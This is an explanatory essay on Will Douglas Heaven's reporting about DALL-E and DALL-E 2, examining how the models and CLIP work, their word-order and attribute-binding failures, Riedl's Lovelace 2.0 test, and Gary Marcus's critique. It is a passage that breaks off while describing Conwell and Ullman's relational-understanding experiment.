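# Will Douglas Heaven on DALL-E and DALL-E 2 as steps toward machine understanding

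## What did Heaven write about DALL-E and DALL-E 2?

DALL-E and DALL-E 2 are text-to-image models, programs that generate a picture from a written description, called a prompt or caption. OpenAI, an AI company in San Francisco, announced DALL-E in January 2021 and DALL-E 2 in April 2022. A user could ask for an armchair in the shape of an avocado and get a range of plausible ones. Results like these started an argument about whether a program that can draw what a sentence describes has in any sense understood the sentence.

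Will Douglas Heaven, senior editor for AI at MIT Technology Review, covered both announcements for the magazine. His January 2021 article was "This avocado armchair could be the future of AI", and the headline of his April 2022 article called a picture of an astronaut on a horse "a milestone in AI's journey to make sense of the world". He has a doctorate in computer science from Imperial College London and a master's in philosophy from University College London, according to his SXSW London speaker biography.

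### The armchair

Heaven's 2021 article begins with a flaw in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. GPT-3 had learned from a vast amount of text to write fluently on almost any subject, but in Heaven's judgment it does not know what it is talking about. It learned about avocados only from sentences about them, and nothing in its training connects the word to a green fruit with a stone in it. Researchers call this connection grounding, and one proposed way to supply it is to train a model on images as well as text. DALL-E and CLIP, which OpenAI announced at the same time, are both multimodal, meaning that they work with more than one kind of data. CLIP scores how well a caption fits an image.

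Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told Heaven that AI would understand language better because it would be able to see what words and sentences mean. He was more cautious in his short essay *Ilya Sutskever*, which looked ahead to 2021. He wrote that text describes a good deal of the world but leaves much out, and that people learn from what they see and hear as well as from what they read. A model that takes in similar data should therefore learn concepts in a more human way. He called this "an aspiration" and added that "it has yet to be proven".

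Sutskever expected pictures to improve a model's grasp of *language*. DALL-E turns language into pictures, so its avocado armchair is at best indirect evidence for his prediction. It doesn't show whether a model that has seen many pictures of avocados reads or writes about them any better than one that has seen none.

There is still a reason to treat drawing as a sign of understanding, and it predates DALL-E. A September 2020 article, which the blog Daily Quiddity reposted as *Models are learning how to generate images from captions* (2020), describes work at the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), a research institute in Seattle. A child who has learned the word for a thing can draw it when it is not there. The AI2 researchers asked existing models that handled both text and images to do the same, and got nonsensical patterns of pixels. Ani Kembhavi, who led the institute's computer vision team,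 explained that the task is hard because a caption specifies only part of a picture, and the model has to fill in the rest from common sense. OpenAI's *DALL·E*, the post that announced the model, gives the example of a painting of a capybara in a field at sunrise. The painting may need a shadow, depending on which way the animal faces, though the caption never mentions one.

Heaven's evidence comes from captions that OpenAI's researchers chose because they thought the model would not have encountered such objects before. Two that worked well were the avocado armchair and a baby daikon radish in a tutu walking a dog. Aditya Ramesh, who worked on DALL-E, said he was most surprised that it could join two unrelated concepts into "something kind of functional". Neatorama's *The Future Of AI Lies In An Avocado Armchair* (2021) reproduces his remark in a long extract from the article. Heaven immediately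 tempers the remark by pointing out that half an avocado already looks a little like a high-backed armchair, with the pit as the cushion. OpenAI explains the design the same way. It is impressive that a program found this resemblance at all, but the resemblance also makes the armchair an easy case compared with combining a snail and a harp, which don't look alike.

Heaven lists "a snail made of harp" among DALL-E's failures; the pictures combine the snail and the harp in odd ways. OpenAI describes a related fault, in which DALL-E sometimes draws the concepts side by side instead of merging them. This could also happen with the avocado armchairs. When asked for a stained-glass window with a blue strawberry, the model sometimes produced a blue window with a red strawberry. It also had trouble with captions that named too many objects. OpenAI's example is a hedgehog in a red hat, yellow gloves,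 a blue shirt and green pants, where the model has to match four colors to four garments. The company reported that the success rate "decreases sharply" as more objects are added. Heaven also mentions signs that DALL-E was copying pictures it had encountered online.

Heaven reports that rewording a caption can change the result even when the meaning stays the same. OpenAI was harsher about its own model, writing that for scenes with several objects, equivalent captions "often yield no correct interpretations". This failure matters most for grounding because someone who knows what a sentence refers to should respond in much the same way to a synonymous sentence. A system that succeeds with one and fails with the other seems to be responding, at least in part, to the wording.

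For each caption in the interactive displays in OpenAI's post, DALL-E made 512 images, another model called CLIP ranked them, and the company showed the top 32. People picked only the thumbnails and standalone pictures by hand. This selection favors DALL-E, but the rule is public, so readers can allow for it.

The same post describes how OpenAI tested DALL-E on Raven's progressive matrices, a visual IQ test in which one completes a pattern. This looks more like a test of intelligence than drawing the armchair does. The model often solved the matrices that continue a simple pattern but got almost none of the hardest set right. It generally did worse when the researchers inverted the colors, which should make no difference to a person.

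Like Heaven, Axios described the work in ambitious terms. On the day of the announcement, its article *A new AI model draws images from text* (2021) presented DALL-E and CLIP as steps in an effort to build systems with "elements of general intelligence". Heaven's article is narrower and focuses on whether pictures can teach a machine what words refer to.

### The astronaut

Fifteen months after DALL-E, DALL-E 2 produced far better pictures. The milestone in the second headline is one of them, a picture of an astronaut riding a horse that is sharp enough to pass for a photograph at a glance. OpenAI demonstrated DALL-E 2 to Heaven, who warned readers that the company's examples were cherry-picked.

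That passing warning matters because readers in 2022 had no selection rate like the 32 out of 512 reported in 2021, and few outsiders could find one. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2*, the company began with a preview for a limited number of trusted users. It didn't open a beta until July, so a reporter writing in April had to rely on what OpenAI chose to show.

Even so, Heaven reports that DALL-E 2 stumbles on prompts such as "a red cube on top of a blue cube", where it has to give each object its own color. OpenAI traced this weakness to CLIP. The blue strawberry showed the same problem in a much more complex scene. Axios' *This new AI can create realistic images from your text commands*, by a reporter who also had a demonstration that week, mentions trouble with counting, as in a cat with eight legs, and with prompts that go against what the model has learned to expect, as in a big mouse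 chasing a small lion. DALL-E 2 is hard to place on any ordinary scale of ability, since it can draw teddy bears mixing chemicals in a laboratory but has difficulty with two cubes.

The people Heaven interviewed disagreed about whether models like DALL-E 2 are progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Prafulla Dhariwal, a research scientist at OpenAI, called models that connect vision and language a crucial step toward AGI. Oren Etzioni, then head of AI2, held that DALL-E 2 brings AGI no closer.

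A picture of an astronaut on a horse does little to settle the disagreement between Dhariwal and Etzioni. Dhariwal claims that a general intelligence will have to perceive the world much as people do, so learning to connect words with images is a step toward it. One can accept that and still think, as Etzioni does, that the program has only become very good at drawing. Dhariwal also helped build DALL-E 2, which is a reason to want more than his word. His claim would be stronger if training a model to connect words and pictures made it better at something else, but the demonstration gave no evidence on this either way.

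Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech who works on storytelling and machine creativity, addressed a narrower question, and his answer seems the most useful. He credited DALL-E 2 with some basic understanding that overlaps with ours, and used the concept of a bee to explain what he meant. Such an example might start with a person's idea of a bee, which includes stripes, wings, flowers, honey, a noise and the memory of having been stung. A model trained on captioned pictures could share the stripes and the flowers but have nothing that corresponds to the sting. On this view, understanding is a matter of degree, and one can ask which parts of a concept a model has. Riedl's position is compatible with Etzioni's, since a machine might share much of our idea of a bee without being any closer to doing most of what people do.

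### Riedl's test

Heaven brings in Riedl partly because of a test Riedl had devised years earlier with systems rather like DALL-E in mind. It was meant to replace the Turing test, which a machine passes if a person conversing with it by text cannot tell that it is a machine. In a Georgia Tech news release, Riedl called this a weak measure "because it relies on deception". In 2014, for example, a chatbot called Eugene Goostman evaded questions and convinced 30 percent of the judges at a contest that it was human. MIT Technology Review's *Rewriting the Rules of Turing's Imitation Game* (2015) reports that when someone asked whether a shoebox or Mount Everest was bigger, the chatbot replied that it could not choose just then.

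In 2001 Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci proposed an earlier alternative, the Lovelace Test. They named it after Ada Lovelace, the nineteenth-century mathematician who wrote that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine had no pretensions to originate anything. A machine passes if it produces something, can do so again, and its designer cannot explain how. Riedl objects that no machine could ever pass, because anyone able to build the system could, with enough time, work out how it arrived at its output.

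Riedl (2014), in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*, drops the requirement of mystery and replaces it with requests. The test runs like this:

- A human evaluator picks a type of artifact, such as a story or a picture, and a set of constraints on it. A constraint can be anything that one can express in ordinary language.
- The machine makes the artifact.
- The evaluator decides whether the result really is of that type and meets every constraint.
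- A human referee can veto a request that would be unrealistic for an average person.

Riedl did not think a machine's work had to be beautiful. He told an interviewer in Slate's *How Creative Is Your Computer?* (2014) that the average human "can play Pictionary but can't produce a Picasso", and he saw no reason to ask more of a machine. The same interview includes the example Heaven later used, a request to draw a picture of a man holding a penguin.

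A single success means little, since the request may have been too easy. Riedl therefore adds a way of scoring. Each evaluator gives the machine a series of challenges, with one constraint in the first, two in the second and so on, and stops at the first failure. If evaluator *i* stops at challenge *nᵢ*, and there are |*H*| evaluators, the score is

Σ *nᵢ* / |*H*|

If three evaluators stop at the third, fourth and fifth challenges, the score is (3 + 4 + 5) / 3 = 4. Riedl calls this the mean number of challenges passed, but it is one too high because each *nᵢ* includes the challenge that the machine failed. The error doesn't affect comparisons between machines, which are the score's purpose, because every machine gets the same extra point. The test has no pass mark. "Who is to say being above a certain score is intelligent," MIT Technology Review quotes Riedl as asking.

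In the 2022 article, Heaven says DALL-E "scores well" on this test. As evidence, the article includes a social-media post with two penguin pictures, one of which took three rounds to make, with a person doing some of the selecting. In Riedl's test, each new round brings a harder request that the machine must meet alone, whereas these rounds were steps toward one finished picture. Two pictures are also much weaker evidence than a panel of evaluators adding constraints until the machine fails.

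No one knows how DALL-E 2 would have done in a proper trial of Riedl's test, but Heaven's reporting suggests it might have scored quite low with skeptical evaluators. Riedl designed the test to favor skeptics, who may ask for whatever they expect the machine to get wrong. An evaluator who had heard about the cubes could ask for a red cube on top of a blue one. No referee would object, because the request has only a few constraints and any child with crayons can satisfy them.

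The statement holds up in a looser sense. The models that AI2 tried in 2020 turned captions into noise, so a recognizable man with a recognizable penguin is a large advance. If Heaven had written that DALL-E does far better than its predecessors on the kind of request Riedl had in mind, there would be little to dispute. A full trial of Lovelace 2.0 is also a lot to expect of a news story, or even of a laboratory. *Creativity and Machine Learning* (2021), a survey of the field, gives "massive human intervention" as the test's drawback.

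Even a high score in pictures would leave a gap in the argument, because Riedl claims that the test measures intelligence only for types of artifact that need human-level intelligence to make. He argues that stories are such a type, since a storyteller has to plan, know how the world ordinarily works, and keep track of what each character believes and feels. He makes no comparable case for drawings, and drawing a man holding a penguin requires much less than telling a story.

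Later work has not supplied the missing score. In *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence*, Gajewska (2025) tested DALL-E 2's pictures on 46 people in Poland with a background in cognitive or computer science. One of the pictures was the astronaut on the horse, paired with a painting by Alan Bean. Under some conditions the participants did no better than chance at telling the machine's work from an artist's, and they rated the two about equally for looks. But Gajewska used pictures that OpenAI had already posted, to get good ones without errors, so no evaluator set DALL-E 2 a task. The study measured whether people can tell the difference, which is Turing's question, and whether they like the result, a question Riedl had ruled out. It is good evidence that DALL-E 2's best pictures look like human work, but it has little bearing on whether the model can do what one asks.

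### The headlines

In Heaven's January 2021 article, understanding is something that later systems will have if grounding works as Sutskever hopes, and DALL-E is an early sign of it. In the April 2022 article, people are arguing over whether DALL-E 2 already understands something and whether general intelligence is any nearer. The pictures had improved enough to make those questions feel natural, but the evidence had not improved in the same way. Hand-picked examples had replaced a sample chosen by a known rule, and DALL-E 2 still put colors on the wrong objects.

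Both headlines go further than their articles, though "This avocado armchair could be the future of AI" is hedged with "could." Heaven describes training models on words and images together as promising, and the armchair is one of the more successful results of that approach. The prediction that such systems are the future comes from the chief scientist of OpenAI, the company that made them.

The 2022 headline presents AI's journey to make sense of the world as a fact, without a "could", and offers one picture as proof of progress. A few paragraphs later, Etzioni sees no progress toward general intelligence, and Riedl allows only a basic and partial understanding. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus was among those who objected to the headline.

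This doesn't necessarily count against Heaven, because editors often write the headlines. A collection from the magazine's Japanese edition, MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI 世界最高峰のAI 集団が目指す世界* (2023), includes what appears to be the same article under a milder title that Etzioni could have agreed with, which means roughly "'Horse-riding astronaut': AI that draws pictures from text makes surprising progress".

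## How did the two systems turn a caption into a picture?

DALL-E and DALL-E 2 make pictures quite differently, but both depend on CLIP. In 2021 CLIP only ranked DALL-E's finished pictures, whereas in DALL-E 2 it helps generate the pictures, which explains much of the trouble with the two cubes.

### CLIP

CLIP has two neural networks, called encoders. One turns an image into a list of numbers, known as an embedding, and the other does the same for a piece of text. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained the two together on 400 million images and their captions from the internet. They searched for captions containing any of 500,000 terms and took at most 20,000 image-caption pairs per term, so that common subjects wouldn't crowd out rare ones.

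The score for an image and a caption is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 1 if the two point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Training takes a batch of *N* images with their *N* captions and scores every image against every caption. It then adjusts both encoders so that the true pairs score higher and the false pairs lower. If *sᵢⱼ* is the score of image *i* with caption *j*, and *k* is a scaling factor that training also adjusts, the quantity to make small is

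*L* = −(1/2*N*) Σᵢ [ ln( e^(*k sᵢᵢ*) / Σⱼ e^(*k sᵢⱼ*) ) + ln( e^(*k sᵢᵢ*) / Σⱼ e^(*k sⱼᵢ*) ) ]

The first fraction is the probability that CLIP gives to the right caption for image *i*. The second is the probability that it gives to the right image for caption *i*. Here is an invented batch of three, with *k* = 10:

| | "an avocado" | "an armchair" | "a horse" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of an avocado | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
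| Photo of an armchair | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Photo of a horse | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The avocado photo's scaled scores are 3, 1 and 0, so the right caption gets e³ / (e³ + e¹ + e⁰), or 84 percent. The scores in the first column are 3, 2 and 0, and the right photo gets only 71 percent because the armchair photo's score is fairly close. *L* is about 0.19 over the whole table. An untrained model that scored every pair the same would have *L* = ln 3, or about 1.10.

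CLIP's actual training batches held 32,768 image-caption pairs. In his 2021 account, Heaven correctly writes that CLIP has to find an image's caption among 32,768. He leaves out the reverse search, from caption to image, but the omission matters little to a reader.

CLIP could fill in the table above without any grammar, since the word "avocado" is enough to find the avocado. Radford and colleagues first trained a model to predict the exact text of each caption. It learned to recognize objects three times more slowly than a simpler model that predicted only which words occurred, in no particular order (a "bag of words"). When they kept the bag of words but switched from predicting captions to matching them to images, learning became another four times more efficient. The finished CLIP does receive its words in order, so it could use the order if training rewarded doing so.

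### DALL-E

In 2022 Heaven described the first DALL-E as an extension of the technology behind GPT-3, saying that DALL-E predicted the next pixel as if pixels were words in a sentence. Smithsonian Magazine gave much the same explanation. The comparison with GPT-3 is sound, but the account of predicting pixels is a simplification. A color picture of 256 by 256 pixels contains almost 200,000 numbers, and predicting them one by one would take far too much memory. Ramesh, Pavlov and colleagues (2021), in *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation*, add that a model trained on raw pixels tends to use its capacity on fine detail instead of the larger structure that makes objects recognizable.

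OpenAI first trained a separate network to compress each picture into a grid of 32 by 32 tokens. Each token is one of 8,192 possible codes and works roughly like a small tile. This makes the sequence representing the picture 192 times shorter, but loses detail in textures such as a cat's fur. DALL-E is a transformer, the type of network behind GPT-3, with 12 billion adjustable numbers. It trained on 250 million captioned pictures, each presented as up to 256 tokens of text followed by the 1,024 tokens of the image, and learned to predict each token from those before it.

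To make a new picture, DALL-E starts with the caption alone. It draws the first image token at random from the codes it predicts as likely, adds it to the sequence, draws the second, and continues until the grid is full. The compression network then works in reverse and turns the grid into pixels. This process is slow. *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history, gives 30 seconds per image on one graphics processor as an example for models of this kind.

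Because the draws are random, one caption yields both good and bad pictures. CLIP ranked them by their cosine similarity to the caption, the same measure used in its training. Heaven was right that nobody picked the 2021 pictures by hand, but the ranking was still a strict selection. It was stricter in the paper than in OpenAI's displays, because each sample in the paper's comparison with earlier models is the best of 512 candidates. Ramesh and colleagues found that quality rose clearly as the pool grew to 32 candidates, and more slowly after that. A single unranked picture of an avocado armchair would probably have been worse than the ones OpenAI displayed.

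The ranking also has CLIP's weaknesses. If CLIP scores pictures mostly by which objects they contain, a blue window with a red strawberry will score almost as high as the blue strawberry in the caption, and both may be displayed.

CLIP can't have caused such mistakes in 2021, because DALL-E read the caption through its own transformer. The 2021 paper reports that, given a prompt for a baby hedgehog in a Christmas sweater walking a dog, DALL-E sometimes put both animals in sweaters and sometimes drew a hedgehog walking a smaller hedgehog. Attribute binding, or attaching each property to the right object, was a problem before CLIP had any part in the drawing.

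### DALL-E 2

Heaven describes DALL-E 2 as working in two stages. CLIP translates the prompt into an "intermediate form" that captures what a matching picture should have, and a diffusion model then makes the picture. Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*, describe more steps:

1. CLIP's text encoder turns the prompt into a text embedding.
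2. A network called the prior uses the prompt and its embedding to produce an *image* embedding, of the sort CLIP might give to a picture that fits.
3. A diffusion model, the decoder, starts from random noise and removes it over 250 steps, guided by the image embedding, until it has a picture of 64 by 64 pixels.
4. Two smaller diffusion models enlarge the picture to 256 by 256 and then to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, without using the prompt.

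With *y* for the prompt, *z* for the image embedding and *x* for the picture, the paper writes the whole process as

*P*(*x* | *y*) = *P*(*x* | *z*, *y*) · *P*(*z* | *y*)

The last factor is the prior, which Heaven leaves out. His "intermediate form" treats the two embeddings as one. This is a reasonable cut for a magazine article, and the paper calls the prior "not strictly necessary". The decoder produces tolerable pictures when given the text embedding directly. This shortcut scored 16.55 on a standard measure of how far generated pictures differ from real ones, where lower is better, while a small version of the full system scored 7.99. A decoder trained from the start on text embeddings came much closer, at 9.16.

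The prior is still relevant to what interested Heaven. Many pictures fit "an astronaut riding a horse", and the prior narrows them to one kind before the decoder draws anything. Ramesh and colleagues say the image embedding fixes the content of the scene and leaves the decoder to vary the inessential details. Much of the filling-in that Kembhavi had described as common sense therefore happens in the prior, the missing stage.

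### Two cubes

The DALL-E 2 paper reports the same failure that Heaven does, with the same prompt, "a red cube on top of a blue cube." It compares DALL-E 2's samples with those from GLIDE, an OpenAI diffusion model from the previous December. The comparison is informative because DALL-E 2's decoder is essentially GLIDE with CLIP embeddings added. GLIDE, which processes the prompt with its own text encoder, did better with the cubes. Ramesh and colleagues suspected that CLIP's embedding does not record which property belongs to which object. They had kept GLIDE's direct route for the prompt, hoping it would make up for this, but it hardly helped.

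They also tried the decoder on existing pictures. CLIP encoded a picture of differently colored objects, and the decoder rebuilt it from the embedding. The rebuilt pictures often had the colors on the wrong objects, and in one example the relative sizes were unreliable too. A misread prompt can't explain these errors, since the embedding came from a picture. Either the embedding had lost the information or the decoder couldn't recover it. The paper shows only a few such pictures and gives no error rate.

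In exchange for weaker binding, DALL-E 2 produced more varied images. When people compared its output with that of GLIDE, a model four months older, they preferred DALL-E 2 for variety about 70 percent of the time, but for matching the caption only about 45 percent. DALL-E 2 was therefore slightly worse than GLIDE at matching captions, the ability that matters most for Heaven's question.

CLIP's training suggests why its embeddings would not record which object has which color. In a random batch, the other captions alongside "a red cube on top of a blue cube" are about things like weddings, dogs and kitchens, and the words "cube", "red" and "blue" are enough to rule them out. Word order would matter only if the batch also included a picture of a blue cube on top of a red one. If the 400 million pairs included exactly one such picture, the two examples would be in the same batch about once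 in 12,000 passes through the data, and Radford and colleagues made 32 passes.

Two groups tested whether models of this kind really do neglect word order. Thrush, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Winoground*, collected 400 sets of two photographs and two captions, where the captions use the same words in a different order. In one pair, the first caption puts a tree in a shopping cart and the second puts the cart in the tree. A model gets the text point if it prefers the right caption for both images, the image point if it prefers the right image for both captions, and the group point if it does both. The results, in percent, were:

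| | Text | Image | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89.50 | 88.50 | 85.50 |
| CLIP | 30.75 | 10.50 | 8.00 |
| Chance | 25.00 | 25.00 | 16.67 |

CLIP can score below chance because a model that picks the same photograph for both captions gets one match right and one wrong, and so gets no credit. In 26 sets, the swap often changes the words themselves, as in "presenting the watch" and "watching the present". The words alone, without their order, can be enough to match these captions, and CLIP's text score was 81 percent, slightly above the human score. Where the captions swapped only relational words, such as verbs and adjectives, it scored 23 percent.

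Winoground is hard for reasons besides word order. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites an analysis in which 19.5 percent of the examples needed complex reasoning and 12.5 percent had unusual wording. Without those examples, CLIP's group score would still be low, at less than 12 percent, even if all of its successes were among the remaining ones.

Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, built a much larger and plainer test, with more than 50,000 cases. CLIP had to match a photograph to one of two captions, such as "the crouched cat and the open door" and a version with the two adjectives swapped. It chose correctly between captions like these 62 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50. With relations, such as a horse eating grass or grass eating a horse, it was right 59 percent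 of the time according to the paper's detailed table and 63 percent according to its main text. For "on top of", the relation in the cube prompt, it was right in 43 percent of 201 cases. Many of the wrong captions are absurd, so a model that could recognize implausible sentences could have rejected them without using the photograph.

The bag-of-words label is still a little too strong. When Yuksekgonul and colleagues offered a real caption and four scrambled versions, CLIP chose the real one 46 percent of the time on one set of photographs and 59 percent on another, against 20 percent for guessing. They also tested how well CLIP could match images to captions after they shuffled the words in every caption. Its success rate fell from 50.3 to 34.1 percent. CLIP still kept two thirds of its performance, but the drop shows that it had been getting some information from word order.

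The best evidence that the batches are the cause is an experiment in which Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained CLIP further on batches that included similar photographs and captions with words swapped, so that word order mattered. Its score rose from 63 to 81 percent on relations and from 62 to 71 percent on properties. Further training without these additions did little for the relations score. Even with them, the model still did no better than chance at telling left from right.

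Both groups tested a smaller CLIP than the one inside DALL-E 2, so their percentages don't apply directly to DALL-E 2. There is also some doubt about where the information is lost. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) traces the problem to the matching of text to images rather than to either one alone. If so, the image embedding may contain the colors of the cubes in a form that DALL-E 2's decoder failed to use.

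### The apple marked "iPod"

Heaven also wrote in 2021 that CLIP is harder to fool. He had good grounds for this, because Radford and colleagues had found it much more robust than conventionally trained models of equal accuracy, and it did well on sketches, cartoons and statues of familiar objects.

Two months later, *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) showed that a written label could fool CLIP. It mistook an apple with a handwritten "iPod" note on it for an iPod, and a poodle for a piggy bank when dollar signs covered the picture. OpenAI remarked that the trick needs "no more technology than pen and paper". Radford, who developed CLIP, had been the first to notice that it was learning to read. Its training naturally leads to this, since a picture with "iPod" written in it usually has a caption about iPods. Heaven's statement therefore holds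 for changes in how an object looks, but not for writing placed on it.

Ramesh and colleagues tested the apple again for the DALL-E 2 paper, using their own, larger CLIP. Asked to choose among "Granny Smith", "iPod" and "pizza", the model gave the apple labeled "iPod" a 99.98 percent probability of being an iPod. When the label read "pizza", the model still gave "Granny Smith" 94 percent. The researchers then had the decoder draw variations of the "iPod" picture from CLIP's embedding. It usually drew apples and never an iPod. None of the three options described an apple with a note on it, and the embedding evidently held more information about the scene than CLIP's choice suggested.

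## Did DALL-E 2 grasp the concepts it drew?

In *Horse rides astronaut* (2022), Gary Marcus quoted the headline of Heaven's second article and asked whether DALL-E 2 really does "make sense of the world". The pictures amazed him, but he objected to what people concluded from them.

### The reversed prompt

Marcus compares DALL-E 2 to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by stamping out the answers but was watching his master, who unintentionally signaled when to stop. Marcus, who began his career as a cognitive psychologist, concludes that a single result usually has more than one explanation, and that the duller one is often right. A dull explanation of the astronaut picture is that people in pictures with horses are often riding them, so a program could get the scene right from the words "astronaut" and "horse" without working out who is riding whom.

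Reversing the prompt distinguishes between the two explanations. In May 2022 Google announced Imagen, a rival diffusion model, and advertised its "deep level of language understanding". Imagen drew an astronaut riding a horse at least as well as DALL-E 2 did, but when Marcus looked at four of its attempts at "a horse riding an astronaut", all were wrong. CLIP can't have caused these errors, because Imagen processes the prompt with a language model trained on text alone.

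When Marcus pointed this out on Twitter, several researchers offered other explanations. Joscha Bach, an AI researcher, partly conceded the point and joked that Imagen might have had the wrong training set. Luca Ambrogioni, a professor of machine learning, said the model had shown some common sense by rejecting an absurd scene. Gašper Beguš, a professor at Berkeley, wondered whether it had learned which arrangements of things are likely in the world.

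Behnam Neyshabur (2022), a scientist at Google, found that Imagen could draw the scene after all. The prompt "A horse riding on back of an astronaut" sometimes worked, and "a horse riding on shoulders of an astronaut" worked almost every time. Neyshabur admitted that needing to reword the prompt was not ideal, but thought critics should acknowledge the progress.

Marcus thought the rewording refuted every proposed explanation, because it showed that Imagen could draw a horse on top of an astronaut and that common sense wasn't preventing it. He concluded that the fault lay in how the system connected language to images. In his view, it is hard to say a system understands a sensible wording if it draws the picture only for a different one. He added that the failure casts doubt on the original success, which might rest on something "a bit like keyword matching".

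### Partial understanding

Marcus is too quick to dismiss Beguš's explanation. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that when a prompt mentions an astronaut, a horse and riding, a model's training makes an astronaut riding a horse 1,000 times as likely as the reverse. Suppose the word order in "a horse riding an astronaut" favors the reverse by 20 to 1. The usual scene is still ahead by 1,000 / 20, or 50 to 1, so almost every attempt fails. If the words "on shoulders of" raise the evidence for the reverse to 10,000 to 1, the reverse is ahead by 10 to 1 and almost every attempt succeeds.

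A learned expectation can therefore explain both the failure and the success of the rewording. Neyshabur similarly thought that "on shoulders of" gave more hints, whereas people often use "on back of" for riding a horse. Marcus's main complaint still holds, however. In this example, the sentence's grammar affects the image, but much less than it would affect a drawing by a person, who would know what to draw however odd the scene.

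With the original prompt, the grammar and the expectation that people ride horses favor the same picture. The model could get it right without using the grammar at all, so the famous astronaut image is no evidence that it identified the rider from the grammar. The image is still evidence that the model could draw a recognizable astronaut, a recognizable horse and the posture of a rider, even though it failed to reverse the roles.

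This fits Riedl's view that a machine can share parts of a concept. A model might have learned what riding looks like without being able to identify the rider from a sentence. That is a large gap, since riding is a relation between two things and their roles are part of its meaning. But one can describe any failure as partial understanding, so Riedl's view is informative only when one can specify which part is missing, as one can here.

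*Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, a blog post about the GPT language models, challenges Marcus's general practice of inferring a missing ability from ridiculous mistakes. It argues that people's models of the world are also messy and only approximate the tidy kind Marcus finds lacking. This is a fair warning against treating understanding as all or nothing, but it has less force against the reversed prompt, since even small children can keep track of who is on top of whom.

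In *Training Priors Predict Text-To-Image Model Performance*, Lovering and Pavlick (2023) directly tested the influence of training data. They used Stable Diffusion 2.1 because its training data are public, unlike those of DALL-E 2. From about 1.3 billion captions, they extracted combinations of subject, verb and object, such as "dog, chase, ball". They then wrote 769 prompts, generated one picture for each, and collected five ratings of how well each picture matched its prompt.

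Combinations that appeared more often in the captions got higher ratings. Where the reverse never appeared, each tenfold increase in frequency raised the rating by an estimated 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. Lovering and Pavlick also expected "horse riding astronaut" to fail *because* "astronaut riding horse" is common, but they found no strong evidence for this. For combinations absent from the captions, the frequency of the reverse made no significant difference. The usual role of each word mattered more than the frequency of the reverse. A ball is hard to draw as the chaser because "ball" is so often the object of a verb, whatever the verb's subject is. By the same reasoning, "horse riding astronaut" may fail because captions rarely have horses riding anything, rather than because they have astronauts riding horses.

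These results come from a noisy count. Lovering and Pavlick checked 100 captions from which their software had extracted a combination, and 36 should not have yielded one. The results still support a version of Beguš's guess and help explain why the demonstrations looked so good. Lovering and Pavlick cite research on human language which found that, in a large majority of natural sentences, the words reveal who does what to whom even without their order. A model that neglects grammar will therefore seem to follow most captions people write.

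Marcus acknowledged that he had little evidence. Google had not let him try Imagen, and he called his analysis "science from the tea leaves". Another of his examples came from a Berkeley laboratory, which had asked someone at Google to request a picture of a red cone on a gray cube on a blue cylinder. The gray cube was missing, and the red cone stood on a blue cube. This result is suggestive, but a few pictures can't show how often a model fails.

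### Fourteen hard prompts

Marcus had better evidence about DALL-E 2. In April, after one of them got access, Marcus, Davis and Aaronson (2022) reported their tests of the system in *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2*. They wrote 14 prompts aimed at suspected weaknesses, much harder than those in OpenAI's demonstrations, and generated ten images for each at the default settings. Five prompts produced at least one fully correct image, but no prompt produced ten.

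The notes on individual pictures are more revealing than the totals. When a prompt named two or three objects, DALL-E 2 almost always drew all of them, but it was much worse at showing the relations between them. One prompt described a donkey and an octopus holding opposite ends of a rope while a cat jumped over it. Every picture contained a donkey, a cat, a rope and a many-legged creature, but none got more than one of the relations right.

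DALL-E 2 showed common sense in some respects but not others. For a man standing in the shadow of a maple tree in New England in January, it drew the tree without leaves, although the prompt did not mention them. Kembhavi had thought it very difficult to fill in unstated details like this. But none of the pictures put the man in the tree's shadow. For "an old man is talking to his parents", no picture showed an old man with two even older people.

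Going by Marcus and colleagues' descriptions, only about a dozen of the 140 pictures were fully right, and six of these were for a single prompt about a couple in evening wear caught in a downpour with no umbrellas. Results from such small samples are unsteady. When Marcus and colleagues ran the same prompt again as an oil painting, they got five correct pictures. On a third attempt, with nearly the same wording, they got two, and the other eight couples had umbrellas.

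Marcus and colleagues say that the right way to score such results depends on what the pictures are for. A graphic artist who will choose one picture and edit it can judge the system by its best result out of ten, or out of a hundred. Someone who wants AI for a safety-critical task needs it to be right every time. The gap between these standards is wide. If each picture has a probability *p* of being right, independently of the others, then

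*P*(at least one of ten is right) = 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰

*P*(all ten are right) = *p*¹⁰

If a model is right one time in ten, a set of ten pictures will give the artist at least one usable picture 65 percent of the time. Even a model that is right nine times in ten will produce a perfect set only 35 percent of the time. The absence of any perfect set is therefore weaker evidence against DALL-E 2's grasp of the concepts than it sounds, and the five successes are weaker evidence for it.

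The share of all pictures that match the prompt seems a better measure of understanding than whether at least one of ten matches or whether all ten do. A model that placed objects at random would sometimes place them correctly, and people who understand an instruction still make occasional mistakes. But 14 prompts chosen for their difficulty can't give a representative figure.

### The cup on the spoon

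In *Testing Relational Understanding in Text-Guided Image Generation*, the Harvard psychologists Conwell and Ullman (2022) ran a larger and simpler experiment. They chose 15 basic relations, many of which infants grasp early or adults perceive at a glance. Eight were physical, such as *in*, *on*, *under* and *tied to*. Seven were agentic, meaning that someone does something, such as *pushing*, *kicking* and *helping*. They filled each relation five times with pairs drawn at random from six objects and six agents, which produced 75 prompts like "a box on a knife". There were some restrictions, such as allowing only a box or a bowl to have something in it, but otherwise how ordinary each scene was depended on chance.

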